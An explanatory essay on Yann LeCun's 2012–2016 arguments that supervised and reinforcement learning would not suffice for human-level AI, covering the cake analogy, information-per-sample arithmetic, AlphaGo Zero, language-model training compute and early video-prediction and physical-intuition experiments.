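# Yann LeCun on the limits of deep learning and the path to human-level AI, 2012–2016

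## LeCun, the 2012 breakthrough and the 2015 Nature review

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that learn their own features instead of relying on ones designed by engineers. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Between 2012 and 2016, as deep learning became the leading method in one branch of AI after another, LeCun argued that its methods would not by themselves produce human-level AI, meaning AI with all the intellectual abilities of a person. He held that machines would have to learn mostly by predicting unlabelled data. He also thought it unlikely that there would be an AI catastrophe or a near-term "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence.

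### Bell Labs and the lean years

LeCun finished his doctorate in Paris in 1987, worked with Hinton in Toronto for about a year and joined Bell Labs, then AT&T's research arm, in 1988. He arrived with the code for what became the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image. An edge or a loop can appear anywhere in a picture, so a filter that detects it in one place is useful everywhere. Bell Labs had several thousand handwritten zip-code digits, a huge collection for the time, and within two months his network beat every earlier result on them, he told Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning*. Commercial cheque readers followed in the mid-1990s. One of them at some point read 10 to 20 per cent of all US cheques, LeCun told Gregory Piatetsky in early 2014, in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook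 AI Lab*.

Machine-learning researchers still lost interest in neural networks. Many moved to the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and others had developed a few doors from LeCun's office. It classifies a new input by adding up its weighted similarities to stored training examples. Vapnik liked it because theory put a limit on its errors with new data, and he worried that neural networks had no equally good control. LeCun answered that such a machine learned no features of its own, and he got into trouble for calling the whole family of methods "glorified template matching". He argued that a two-layer system working from raw pixels was hopelessly inefficient at recognising an object despite changes of position, lighting and background.

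When AT&T split up in 1996, the cheque-reading business went to another company, and LeCun spent about five years on image compression. He returned to neural networks in 2002 and became a professor at New York University in 2003. Around then he, Hinton and Bengio began what he called a "conspiracy" to revive the subject. They renamed it "deep learning", he told Mitchell, because people had come to mock the term "neural net". In 2007 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected their workshop. They held an unofficial one with Canadian research money, and hundreds of people came.

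### How a deep network learns

A deep network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of scores, one for each possible answer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the layer below by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In most networks of the period that function was max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and otherwise gives zero. A large network in 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights, and training means finding good values for them.

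The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. An error function E measures how far they lie from the desired ones. For every weight w the training program computes the gradient ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error would grow if w grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. Backpropagation finds all these gradients in one backward sweep, using the chain rule of calculus. The program computes how the error depends on the top layer, uses that result to compute how the error depends on the layer beneath, and so on down to the input. The program repeats the sweep over small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Researchers then test the network on examples it has never processed.

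This account describes supervised learning, in which people label the examples with the right answers. A program given a picture labelled "car" adjusts its weights until "car" has the highest score. In unsupervised learning, the data has no labels. A layer can, for instance, learn to encode photographs so that the program can rebuild them from the code. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, guided by a reward, a single number that measures how well things went. When Ball interviewed him for New York University, LeCun gave an example from Facebook, his new employer. A program could learn which stories to show in a user's news feed, with a click on "Like" as the reward.

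### From rejection to ImageNet

In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. Their convolutional network labelled every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. It could label a small image in less than a second on an ordinary processor, and LeCun remembers it as fifty times faster than the best rival, with accuracy that matched or beat the state of the art. All three reviewers were scathing. One objection, he told Mitchell, was that there was no point in learning features that an engineer could build by hand. LeCun wrote to the programme chair that he would tell his students not to bother with CVPR any more. ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper.

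A result in late 2012 changed the reviewers' minds. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs labelled by paid workers, and its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a network with 60 million weights that they trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The contest allowed five guesses per image, and their entry missed the right label on 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Their error rate was about two-fifths lower, which people in the field usually round up to "almost halved".

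Sceptics at the workshop where Krizhevsky presented the result wondered whether it would carry over from classifying whole images to locating objects within them. Within two years, other groups had shown that it did. LeCun said that CVPR went from rejecting papers that used neural networks in 2012 to rejecting papers that didn't by 2014.

In a prologue to the paper's 2017 republication, Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that reviewers had rejected LeCun's paper on principle, because a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun puts more weight on ignorance, since hardly anyone in computer vision knew what a convolutional network was. Both accounts may be true of the same three reviews. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also wrote that the same training method had disappointed its advocates in the 1980s because deep networks had needed "far more labeled data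 and hugely more computation".

### The pre-training surprise

That diagnosis was awkward for LeCun, who had spent years working from a different one. Most researchers believed that a deep network with random starting weights would get stuck at poor weights that no small change could improve. Around 2006 Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and others proposed unsupervised pre-training to avoid this. The program first trains one layer at a time on unlabelled data, and each layer learns to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. It then adds an output layer and adjusts the whole network with labelled examples. The method worked well for recognising handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians when labels were scarce, and from 2009 it helped set records in speech recognition.

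Large networks then turned out not to need pre-training. With the max(0, z) function, careful scaling of the signals and a few other tricks, supervised training from random weights was enough, and poor local solutions were rarely a problem in practice. Pre-training still helped with small data sets. LeCun conceded the point early and publicly, telling Piatetsky that many of the recent applications were purely supervised and "not very different from the neural nets of the late 80's and early 90's", apart from faster chips, bigger data sets and a few new techniques.

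In a 2015 interview, LeCun said that unsupervised methods now worked, but that "you can beat them by just collecting more data" and training on the labels. Industry used supervised learning for that reason. He said this would change, because babies learn, without anyone naming things for them, that the world is three-dimensional and that hidden objects still exist.

LeCun knew that his best-known opinion of these years went against the trend of his own field's results. The contest results neither refuted nor supported it, since the contests measured tasks for which somebody had already paid for a million labels. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had drawn the simpler conclusion from the same evidence that their results would improve if they just waited for faster chips and bigger data sets.

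### Facebook AI Research

Companies moved quickly, as they already had in speech recognition. LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that within eighteen months of the first papers, practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used a neural network. Google hired Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Facebook approached LeCun in the summer of 2013, but he declined because he did not want to leave his university or move to California. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, tried again in late November, this time in person at his house.

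LeCun remembers setting three conditions: the laboratory would do open research and publish its work, he would stay in New York, and he would keep his post at New York University part-time. Zuckerberg agreed. The last two conditions also appear in the interview LeCun gave Ball at the time of his appointment. The first comes from his later account, though it fits the laboratory's long record of published papers and free software. A week after he was hired, LeCun told The Daily Beast, in *Facebook's Robot Philosopher King*, that he meant to make it "the world's most prominent lab in AI research". The laboratory, Facebook's first significant investment in fundamental research, later had 50 researchers and plans for 100, according to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us*.

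LeCun's doubts about deep learning therefore came from a man whose job was to build more of it, with a large company's money.

### The Nature review

On 28 May 2015 Nature published "Deep learning", a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. It is the closest thing to an official statement by the field's founders, and most of it is a list of successes. Deep networks had broken records in image and speech recognition. They had outperformed other machine-learning methods at predicting the activity of possible drug molecules, analysing data from particle accelerators and reconstructing brain circuits. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton made a weaker claim for language, where they called the results "extremely promising". They expected many more successes soon, because deep learning needs little engineering by hand and so benefits directly from more computing power and data.

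LeCun, Bengio and Hinton emphasized translation more than any other achievement. One network processes an English sentence word by word and ends in an internal state, a long list of numbers they call a "thought vector". A second network starts from that state and produces a French sentence, one probable word after another. This rather naive scheme had quickly become competitive with the best existing systems. They thought its success raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbols and rules of inference.

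The short closing section, on the future, opens with unsupervised learning, which had revived interest in the field but was then overshadowed by supervised methods. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton admit that they have hardly discussed it, but they expect it to become "far more important in the longer term" because people and animals discover the structure of the world mostly by observing it.

The human eye sees sharply only in a small central area and moves to wherever the task requires. LeCun and his co-authors expected much of the progress in computer vision to come from networks that also choose where to look, using reinforcement learning. They wrote that such systems were "in their infancy" but already beat passive ones at some classification tasks.

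LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that networks would understand sentences and whole documents much better once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. They were largely right, but they had in mind recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence and keep a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and large language models later adopted, uses attention without recurrence.

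"Deep learning" ends with its most ambitious claim, that major progress in AI will come from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning. This, it argues, will take new paradigms that replace rule-based manipulation of symbols "by operations on large vectors". The evidence was thin: networks with an added memory that could sort short lists or answer questions about a fifteen-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*.

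LeCun wrote the review with two co-authors, so each of these sentences can't safely be attributed to him. The passage on unsupervised learning matches what he was saying on his own that year. The passage on vision fits his views less well, since in 2016 he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that the three cited each other heavily and left out Alexey Ivakhnenko, who had published a working learning algorithm for deep networks in 1965.

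### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of deep learning at the time, had made his case before Facebook hired LeCun. On 23 November 2012, John Markoff (2012) reported in The New York Times on "startling gains" from deep learning and on the hope of machines that converse, drive cars and work in factories. Marcus replied two days later in The New Yorker with *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He called deep learning important work with immediate practical uses, but only part of what an intelligent machine needs. He argued that it had no way to represent causal relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious means of logical inference. He also thought it would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". He considered Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz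 show Jeopardy!, a better model because it used techniques like deep learning as one element among many, including statistical inference and deductive reasoning.

The argument behind this list goes back to a book Marcus published in 2001, and he restated it in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). Someone who understands x = y + 2 can apply it to any number, including one they have never seen. Marcus calls y a variable and calls giving it a value "binding". The sibling relation works the same way. If Ann is Bob's sibling, then Bob is Ann's, whoever they are. Classical AI programs can do this automatically because they consist of rules over variables. Marcus argued that a multilayer network has to approximate the rule from many examples.

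The successes in translation did not directly answer this objection. A large collection of translated text contains most common patterns many times, so a network can do well on it without applying a rule to something completely new. But Marcus had no proof that networks could not learn to do this, and in 2018 he agreed that nobody had formally established such a limit.

Marcus also complained that the Nature review said almost nothing about the limits of deep learning. This fairly describes the review's tone but is a little harsh on its last page, which names both unsupervised learning and complex reasoning as work still to do. He quoted the review's final sentence without the words "by operations", which removed the alternative the review was proposing.

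The two sides agreed on a good deal. Marcus praised convolutional networks and never wanted to abandon deep learning. LeCun and his Nature co-authors thought that recognising patterns from labelled examples would not be enough and that systems would also need to reason. They disagreed about the form reasoning should take. Marcus wanted explicit symbols working beside the networks, while LeCun and his co-authors wanted to use vectors instead of symbols. Even this disagreement was smaller than the rhetoric suggested, because Marcus allowed that a network might implement symbols in its own units, and he was "cautiously optimistic" about memory networks as a step in that direction.

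## Why he thought labels and rewards were not enough

LeCun worried more about the data deep networks learned from than about whether they could represent rules, which Marcus doubted. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, the abstract of a 2016 summer school lecture, LeCun wrote that the "vast majority" of advances in deep learning used data that people had annotated. He thought machines would need to learn from unannotated data to acquire common sense, and he called this the challenge of AI research for the next decade.

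He put the case to a much larger audience on 5 December 2016, in a keynote at the NIPS conference. The abstract is titled *Predictive Learning*, his new name for unsupervised learning in which a machine predicts any hidden part of its input from the rest. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes the line people remember, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". He called supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry.

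The proportions came from an estimate of how much information the machine has to predict for each training example. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised (predictive) | Sponge | Any part of its input from any other part | Millions of bits |
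| Supervised | Icing | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Reinforcement | Cherry | A reward that arrives once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |

LeCun was already showing such figures in September 2016, at a conference that The Register covered in *Facebook's AI boss is on a mission to end spoon-fed machine intelligence*. He was counting how much a machine can learn from each example, but the reporter took the figures for the amount of data that people must feed in, and concluded that unsupervised learning needs at least 100 times more computing power.

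### Counting bits

When a machine's wrong prediction is corrected, the correction can carry no more information than the right answer does. A large network has many weights to set, so it needs either a great many examples or examples that each give it a lot to predict. In *A Path to AI*, slides from January 2017 that the Future of Life Institute put online, LeCun supported this argument with a calculation by Hinton.

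Hinton had made the argument while answering questions on Reddit in 2014. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and their strengths act like the weights in a neural network. A life lasts about 10^9 seconds. That is only 32 years, but it is close enough for this purpose.

10^14 synapses ÷ 10^9 seconds = 10^5 synapses per second

The brain would have to take in 100,000 pieces of data every second to get one per synapse over a lifetime, and only the senses supply that much. If a parent named an object every second, day and night, and each name carried 10 bits, the child would end up with 10^10 bits, or one for every 10,000 synapses. A one-bit reward every second would provide one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Hinton concluded that people must do a lot of unsupervised learning, and LeCun noted that Hinton had been saying so since the late 1970s.

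The argument's weak point is its assumption that experience must set each synapse separately. Genes may determine part of the wiring, and many different combinations of synapse strengths may work equally well.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper on the ImageNet network, makes the same calculation. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes log₂(1,000) bits, or about 10, so the labels on 1.2 million photographs held about 12 million bits. The network had 60 million weights, which works out to about a fifth of a bit per weight. The paper calls this "insufficient to learn so many parameters without considerable overfitting". Overfitting means that a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

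Krizhevsky and his colleagues had two main remedies. They trained on shifted and mirrored crops of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at every training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. With these measures, their network won the contest by a wide margin, even though it had five times as many weights as there were bits of information in the labels. LeCun's convolutional design also helped, because it builds in knowledge about images that the network then doesn't have to learn from labels. Labels are scarce for a large network, but the calculation doesn't show that the network can't learn from them.

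The same photographs show where "millions of bits" comes from. Krizhevsky and his colleagues scaled each one to 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value, or about 1.6 million bits per photograph. The whole collection held about 1.9 trillion bits, roughly 160,000 times as many as its labels.

Most of those bits are of little use. Neighbouring pixels nearly repeat each other, and a system would learn almost nothing about grass from the exact pattern of blades in a lawn. A label has only ten bits, but a person chose them because they matter. LeCun acknowledged the problem on a January 2017 slide, where he wrote "But these are unreliable bits!" under "Millions of bits per trial." The slides give no way to convert raw bits into useful ones, so the proportions of the cake illustrate his argument but can't be used as measurements.

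### The case for rewards

Reinforcement learning, the method LeCun was belittling, had produced some of the most impressive results of the day. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had used it to build programs that outplayed people at Atari video games. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles at the board game Go. LeCun told Mitchell that in those years reinforcement learning was supposed to be "the ticket" to truly intelligent machines. He never believed it, because a reward is one number and carries so little information that a program needs an enormous number of trials, which it can have only in a game or a simulation.

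He insisted that this was "not a jab", and he pointed out in his slides that Facebook's laboratory had itself won a 2016 competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom. He was criticizing model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their consequences. He said it worked in games, but "it doesn't really work in the real world".

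DeepMind researchers replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, meaning that a program can receive many rewards, not just one. At NIPS in 2017, Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture again and supported its point with a method called Hindsight Experience Replay. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another, it ordinarily gets no reward and learns almost nothing. Abbeel's method treats the attempt as if the second spot had been the goal, which turns a failure into a successful example. This works only where one goal can be substituted for another after the fact, but it shows that rewards need not be as rare as LeCun's slide implied.

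Silver and Sutton (2025) later gave the fullest statement of the rival view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that learning from human data can make a system competent at many things but probably can't take it far beyond people. Good human data will run out, while the data an agent produces by acting improves as the agent does. They also wanted rewards to come from the world, for example from exam results or the measured strength of a material. If a human judge scores each action in advance, the agent can't find a strategy the judge doesn't appreciate.

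They answered the complaint that a reward is only one number by arguing that a simple goal in a complicated environment can require a wide range of skills, so pursuing a single reward well enough might produce broad intelligence. Their best example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

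Silver and Sutton conceded that the agents of the game-playing years "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality, as LeCun had said at the time. They also suggested that agents should learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. LeCun's slides recommended the same thing and credited it to Sutton, whose 1991 Dyna system let an agent try out actions in an internal model. They therefore disagreed with LeCun mainly about whether agents should do most of their learning from reward or from prediction.

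### LeCun's challenge at Go

AlphaGo learned from human games as well as from rewards. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. On 12 March 2016, after AlphaGo had won three games out of three, LeCun congratulated the team on Facebook and asked whether they could do it "purely through reinforcement learning", without recorded human games. Netimperative's *Battle of the brains* (2016) treated this as criticism from a competitor, since Facebook was also building a Go program.

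DeepMind answered nineteen months later. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which Nature published on 19 October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero. It used one network with two outputs: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the winner. The weights started out random. Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by p and v, and turned the number of times it had explored each move into a second set of probabilities, π. These usually favoured much stronger moves than p did. At the end of the game the program recorded the result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the weights θ to reduce

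l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner, the second penalises differences between the network's choice of moves and the search's, and the third discourages large weights. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better targets for the next round.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had used human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

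That met LeCun's challenge in full, but it didn't refute his general view, because he had always accepted that reinforcement learning works in games. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the consequences of any move easily and without error, which no robot can do in a kitchen. It also needed 4.9 million games of practice, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

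The result is a stronger challenge to his arithmetic. The outcomes of 4.9 million games carry at most 4.9 million bits, less than half of what the ImageNet labels held, yet they were the only external feedback the program used to reach superhuman play. Most of the training signal came from π, which set a target for every possible move at every turn. The program computed these targets from the rules and its own search. "A few bits" describes the reward correctly, but a system that learns from rewards can get much more information from other sources.

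### Language models

Prediction had its great success in text. Developers first train a large language model, which is a very large network, to predict the next word or word fragment. They call this stage pre-training, and they then train the model further to make it useful. Pre-training doesn't require anyone to label the text, because the text already contains the next word. This is predictive learning as LeCun defined it. In 2019 he renamed the sponge in his cake analogy "self-supervised learning" because the data supplies its own answers.

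LeCun told Manyika in a 2026 conversation that he had advocated the method for years but "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP", the processing of human language (LeCun and Manyika). Language didn't particularly interest him, and he had spent at least ten years trying to predict video, which proved much harder.

The training of early chatbots closely matched his cake analogy. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and reports the computation used to train it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised training on answers written by people took 4.9, and reinforcement learning from human ratings took 60. Prediction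 thus used about 98 per cent of the total and reinforcement learning less than 2 per cent, although reinforcement learning, the cherry in his analogy, already used about twelve times as much computation as supervised training, the icing.

The use of reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since. According to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, developers at first used so little of it that they could scale it up 10- or 100-fold before doubling the total cost of training. From late 2024 they used it to train models that reason at length before answering, with rewards for answers that a computer could check. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained model, GPT-4o. It credited 18 months of OpenAI's progress to the later stages of training alone, and said the company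 had since fixed its pre-training problems.

Figures for how the leading laboratories split computation between pre-training and later training are hard to find. Some of the clearest concern Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied, Cursor used more computation to train its Composer 1.5 model after pre-training, chiefly through reinforcement learning, than had gone into pre-training the base model. Creeta reported in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85 per cent of the total computation for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure covers more than reinforcement learning. For the previous model, Composer 2, the additional training included further next-word prediction, mostly on code.

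Two papers from 2026 examine how best to split a training budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes an experiment in which models received different amounts of pre-training, and the rest of a fixed budget went to reinforcement learning. For a tiny model of 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. With a small budget, extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for weak pre-training. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* reports that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls.

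Pre-training still gives a model far more information per word fragment than reinforcement learning does. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pre-training, each fragment gives the model about 3 bits, so 10,000 fragments give about 30,000. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 fragments of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, which gives it one bit at most. The gap approaches the one on LeCun's slide, roughly a million to one, only on long programming tasks, where the model may write a million fragments. Ord warned that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise the yield from reinforcement learning, and that much of what a model learns from the internet is of little use.

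A single bit is also the best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This equals 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A network with random weights would practically never write a working program, so rewards would teach it almost nothing. Pre-training raises p enough for rewards to become informative. Cursor's experience supports this. Rush wrote in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower prediction error in pre-training led to better results from reinforcement learning afterwards. The NIPS abstract had similarly called predictive models a necessary component of reinforcement learning.

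Ord guesses that rewards have achieved so much with so little information because they give depth in a narrow area, whereas prediction gives breadth. DeepMind's training on one Atari game usually made its system worse at learning another, while text covers every subject that people have written about. He expects skills learned from rewards to transfer less to untrained areas. It is also unclear how long developers can keep adding reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* calculated that they need 10,000 times more of it to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that the data behind this estimate is thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient.

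The cake is still a good picture of where a model's information comes from, but for at least one commercial model it no longer shows where the computation goes. LeCun's claim that reinforcement learning without a world model doesn't really work outside games has held up worst. Programming and mathematics are counterexamples, and AI settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Both do resemble Go in that a program can make millions of attempts and a computer can check the results, as LeCun acknowledged to Manyika. He told Mitchell that the few successes in robotics still depend on training in simulation first. His claim remains plausible for tasks where each attempt is slow or expensive, or where success is hard to judge.

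## The path he proposed: machines that predict the world

LeCun expected predictive learning to give machines common sense, which he defined in his talks of the winter of 2016–17 as "the ability to fill in the blanks". He illustrated this with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", where "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so the reader has to know that a thing must be smaller than its container to tell what "it" means. Similarly, anyone who reads that Mike picked up his bag and left the room can fill in that the bag has gone too.

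LeCun counted many other things as blanks, such as the hidden part of a half-covered object, a missed word in speech, the events that led to the present, and the consequences of an action. He thought a machine that could fill these in would have learned how the world works.

The trophy sentence is no longer a good test. It is a Winograd schema, and by about 2020 language models trained only on text could resolve most of the standard ones. Either text contains a good deal of physical common sense, or a machine can solve such puzzles without it.

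### An agent that plans by simulation

LeCun also drew an agent that would put its predictions to use. It chooses what to do in five steps:

1. Perception turns the data from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the state of the world.
2. An "actor" proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model simulates them, predicting the state that would follow each one.
4. A "critic" predicts the cost of those states, meaning how far they would fall short of the agent's objective.
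5. The agent revises the actions until the predicted cost stops falling, and then acts.

If s is a state, a an action, f the world model and C the cost, the agent looks for the actions that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

When f and C are neural networks, backpropagation can calculate how the total cost would change with each action. The agent then plans by using this information to adjust its actions, rather than the networks' weights as in training. LeCun noted that control engineers had planned this way since about 1960, but they wrote the simulator themselves. Nobody can write down rules for everything that happens in a kitchen, so LeCun's agent would have to learn them, mostly by watching.

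### Two equally likely futures

The main obstacle was that the same past can have several futures. Suppose a quantity will be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network must predict it with a single number p. Its average squared error is

½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)² = p² + 1

The average squared error is smallest at p = 0, a value that never occurs. A network that always predicts +1 is exactly right half the time, yet its average error is 2, twice the error at p = 0. Training on squared error therefore teaches the network to predict the average of all the possible futures. In video, if a ball might go left or right, the network predicts a faint blur in both places.

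LeCun wanted the machine to learn an energy function F(X, Y), a score that is low when Y is a plausible future for the past X and high when it isn't. This would replace scoring a prediction by its distance from the one future that happened. For the example above, F could be (y² − 1)², which is 0 at both +1 and −1 but 1 at their impossible average, y = 0.

Lowering the energy of the futures in the training data is easy, but the machine also has to raise it everywhere else, since a function that is low everywhere excludes nothing. A video has too many wrong futures to go through them all. Adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, offered a way to find the ones that matter. One network, the generator, produces a future from the past and a random number. The other, the discriminator, computes F, and training lowers F for real futures and raises it for generated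 ones. The generator learns to produce futures with low energy. If it produces 0, the discriminator learns that 0 is implausible, and the generator has to move towards +1 or −1.

LeCun's slides called this method "the key to predicting under uncertainty", though they added that his group was far from a complete solution.

### Predicting video

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) tried the idea on real video in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*. Their network predicted the next frame from the previous four, and they fed its prediction back in to get a second. The discriminator output the probability that the frames were real, with a high probability playing the role of a low energy. They also tried penalizing predictions whose edges were sharper or softer than those in the true frame.

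They trained the networks on sports clips and tested them on 378 videos from another collection. They scored only the moving areas, because a program can predict a still background by copying it. The scores are in decibels, and a gain of 3 decibels means the squared error falls by about half.

| Method | Next frame | Frame after that |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 |
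| Copying the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Adversarial training | 30.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial training plus edge penalty | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| The same, with extra training on the test collection's kind of video | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Shifting pixels along their current motion | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The network trained on squared error did worse than simply copying the last frame, even though the test also measured squared error. Adversarial training sharpened the pictures, but the best network was barely ahead of a conventional program that estimates how each patch of the image is moving and continues the motion. In a harder test, smaller networks had to predict eight frames at once, and copying the last frame beat all of them.

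Mathieu and colleagues left two parts of LeCun's argument untested. Their network predicted one future for each past instead of a range. They tried adding random noise to the generator, but it made no difference, so they reported results without it. They also assumed that a network that predicts better must have learned more about the world, and left testing this to later work.

### Falling blocks

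Another group at Facebook tested whether a network could learn some physics. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, used a video-game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two to four coloured blocks. Half of the towers fell. Their network, PhysNet, predicted from the first image whether the tower would fall, and drew where each block would be up to four seconds later. The researchers also built 493 real towers from painted wooden cubes.

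PhysNet judged 89.1 per cent of the simulated towers and 66.7 per cent of the real ones correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It beat all ten human volunteers on the simulated towers and roughly matched them on the real ones. When the researchers left four-block towers out of the training, it still judged 77.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 84.7 per cent when they were included. It had therefore learned something about what makes a stack unstable rather than just memorising arrangements.

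LeCun showed PhysNet in his slides as an example of learning physics, but it is weak support for learning by observation because its training was supervised. The simulator supplied the right answer for every tower. Labels supplied by people also helped. A similar network judged 69.0 per cent of the real towers correctly when it was first trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and 59.2 per cent when it wasn't. PhysNet's drawings of where the blocks would land were also blurred when the outcome was uncertain.

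### Keeping track of a story

An agent also has to remember the state of the world when it can't see all of it. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a network with separate memory cells, each of which could follow one person or thing. For example, the sentence "Mary picked up the ball" should update the cells for Mary and the ball. The next sentence, "Mary went to the garden", doesn't mention the ball, but the ball's cell now contains information about Mary, so it can also update to record the garden. The network can then answer a question about where the ball is.

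The network was the first to solve all 20 bAbI tasks, a set of short artificial stories with questions that test skills such as counting, simple deduction and finding a path. A task counted as solved if the error was 5 per cent or less, and the network's average error was 0.5 per cent. In another test, two agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid and the network had to predict their final positions. After 40 steps it made no mistakes, while a standard recurrent network was wrong 22.6 per cent of the time. A version trained on at most 20 steps had an error of only 8 per cent after 80.

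The network needed 10,000 examples of each bAbI task. With 1,000, it failed 15 of the 20 tasks and did worse than an older memory network, a poor result for a programme inspired by how quickly children learn. Henaff and colleagues also said that the network kept track of the present state of a story and did not predict what would happen next. It learned from questions paired with their correct answers. Of the three experiments, only the one on video was predictive learning in LeCun's sense, and it had the least impressive results.

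### Giving up on pixels

LeCun kept working on video for years before he concluded that he had been predicting the wrong thing. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give every word in its vocabulary a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible video frame, he explained in his conversation with Manyika. Most of the detail in a frame also can't be predicted from what came before. According to the Chinese transcript in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), he gave an example at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in September 2026: a camera pointed at the corner of a room doesn't show whether somebody is about to walk in.

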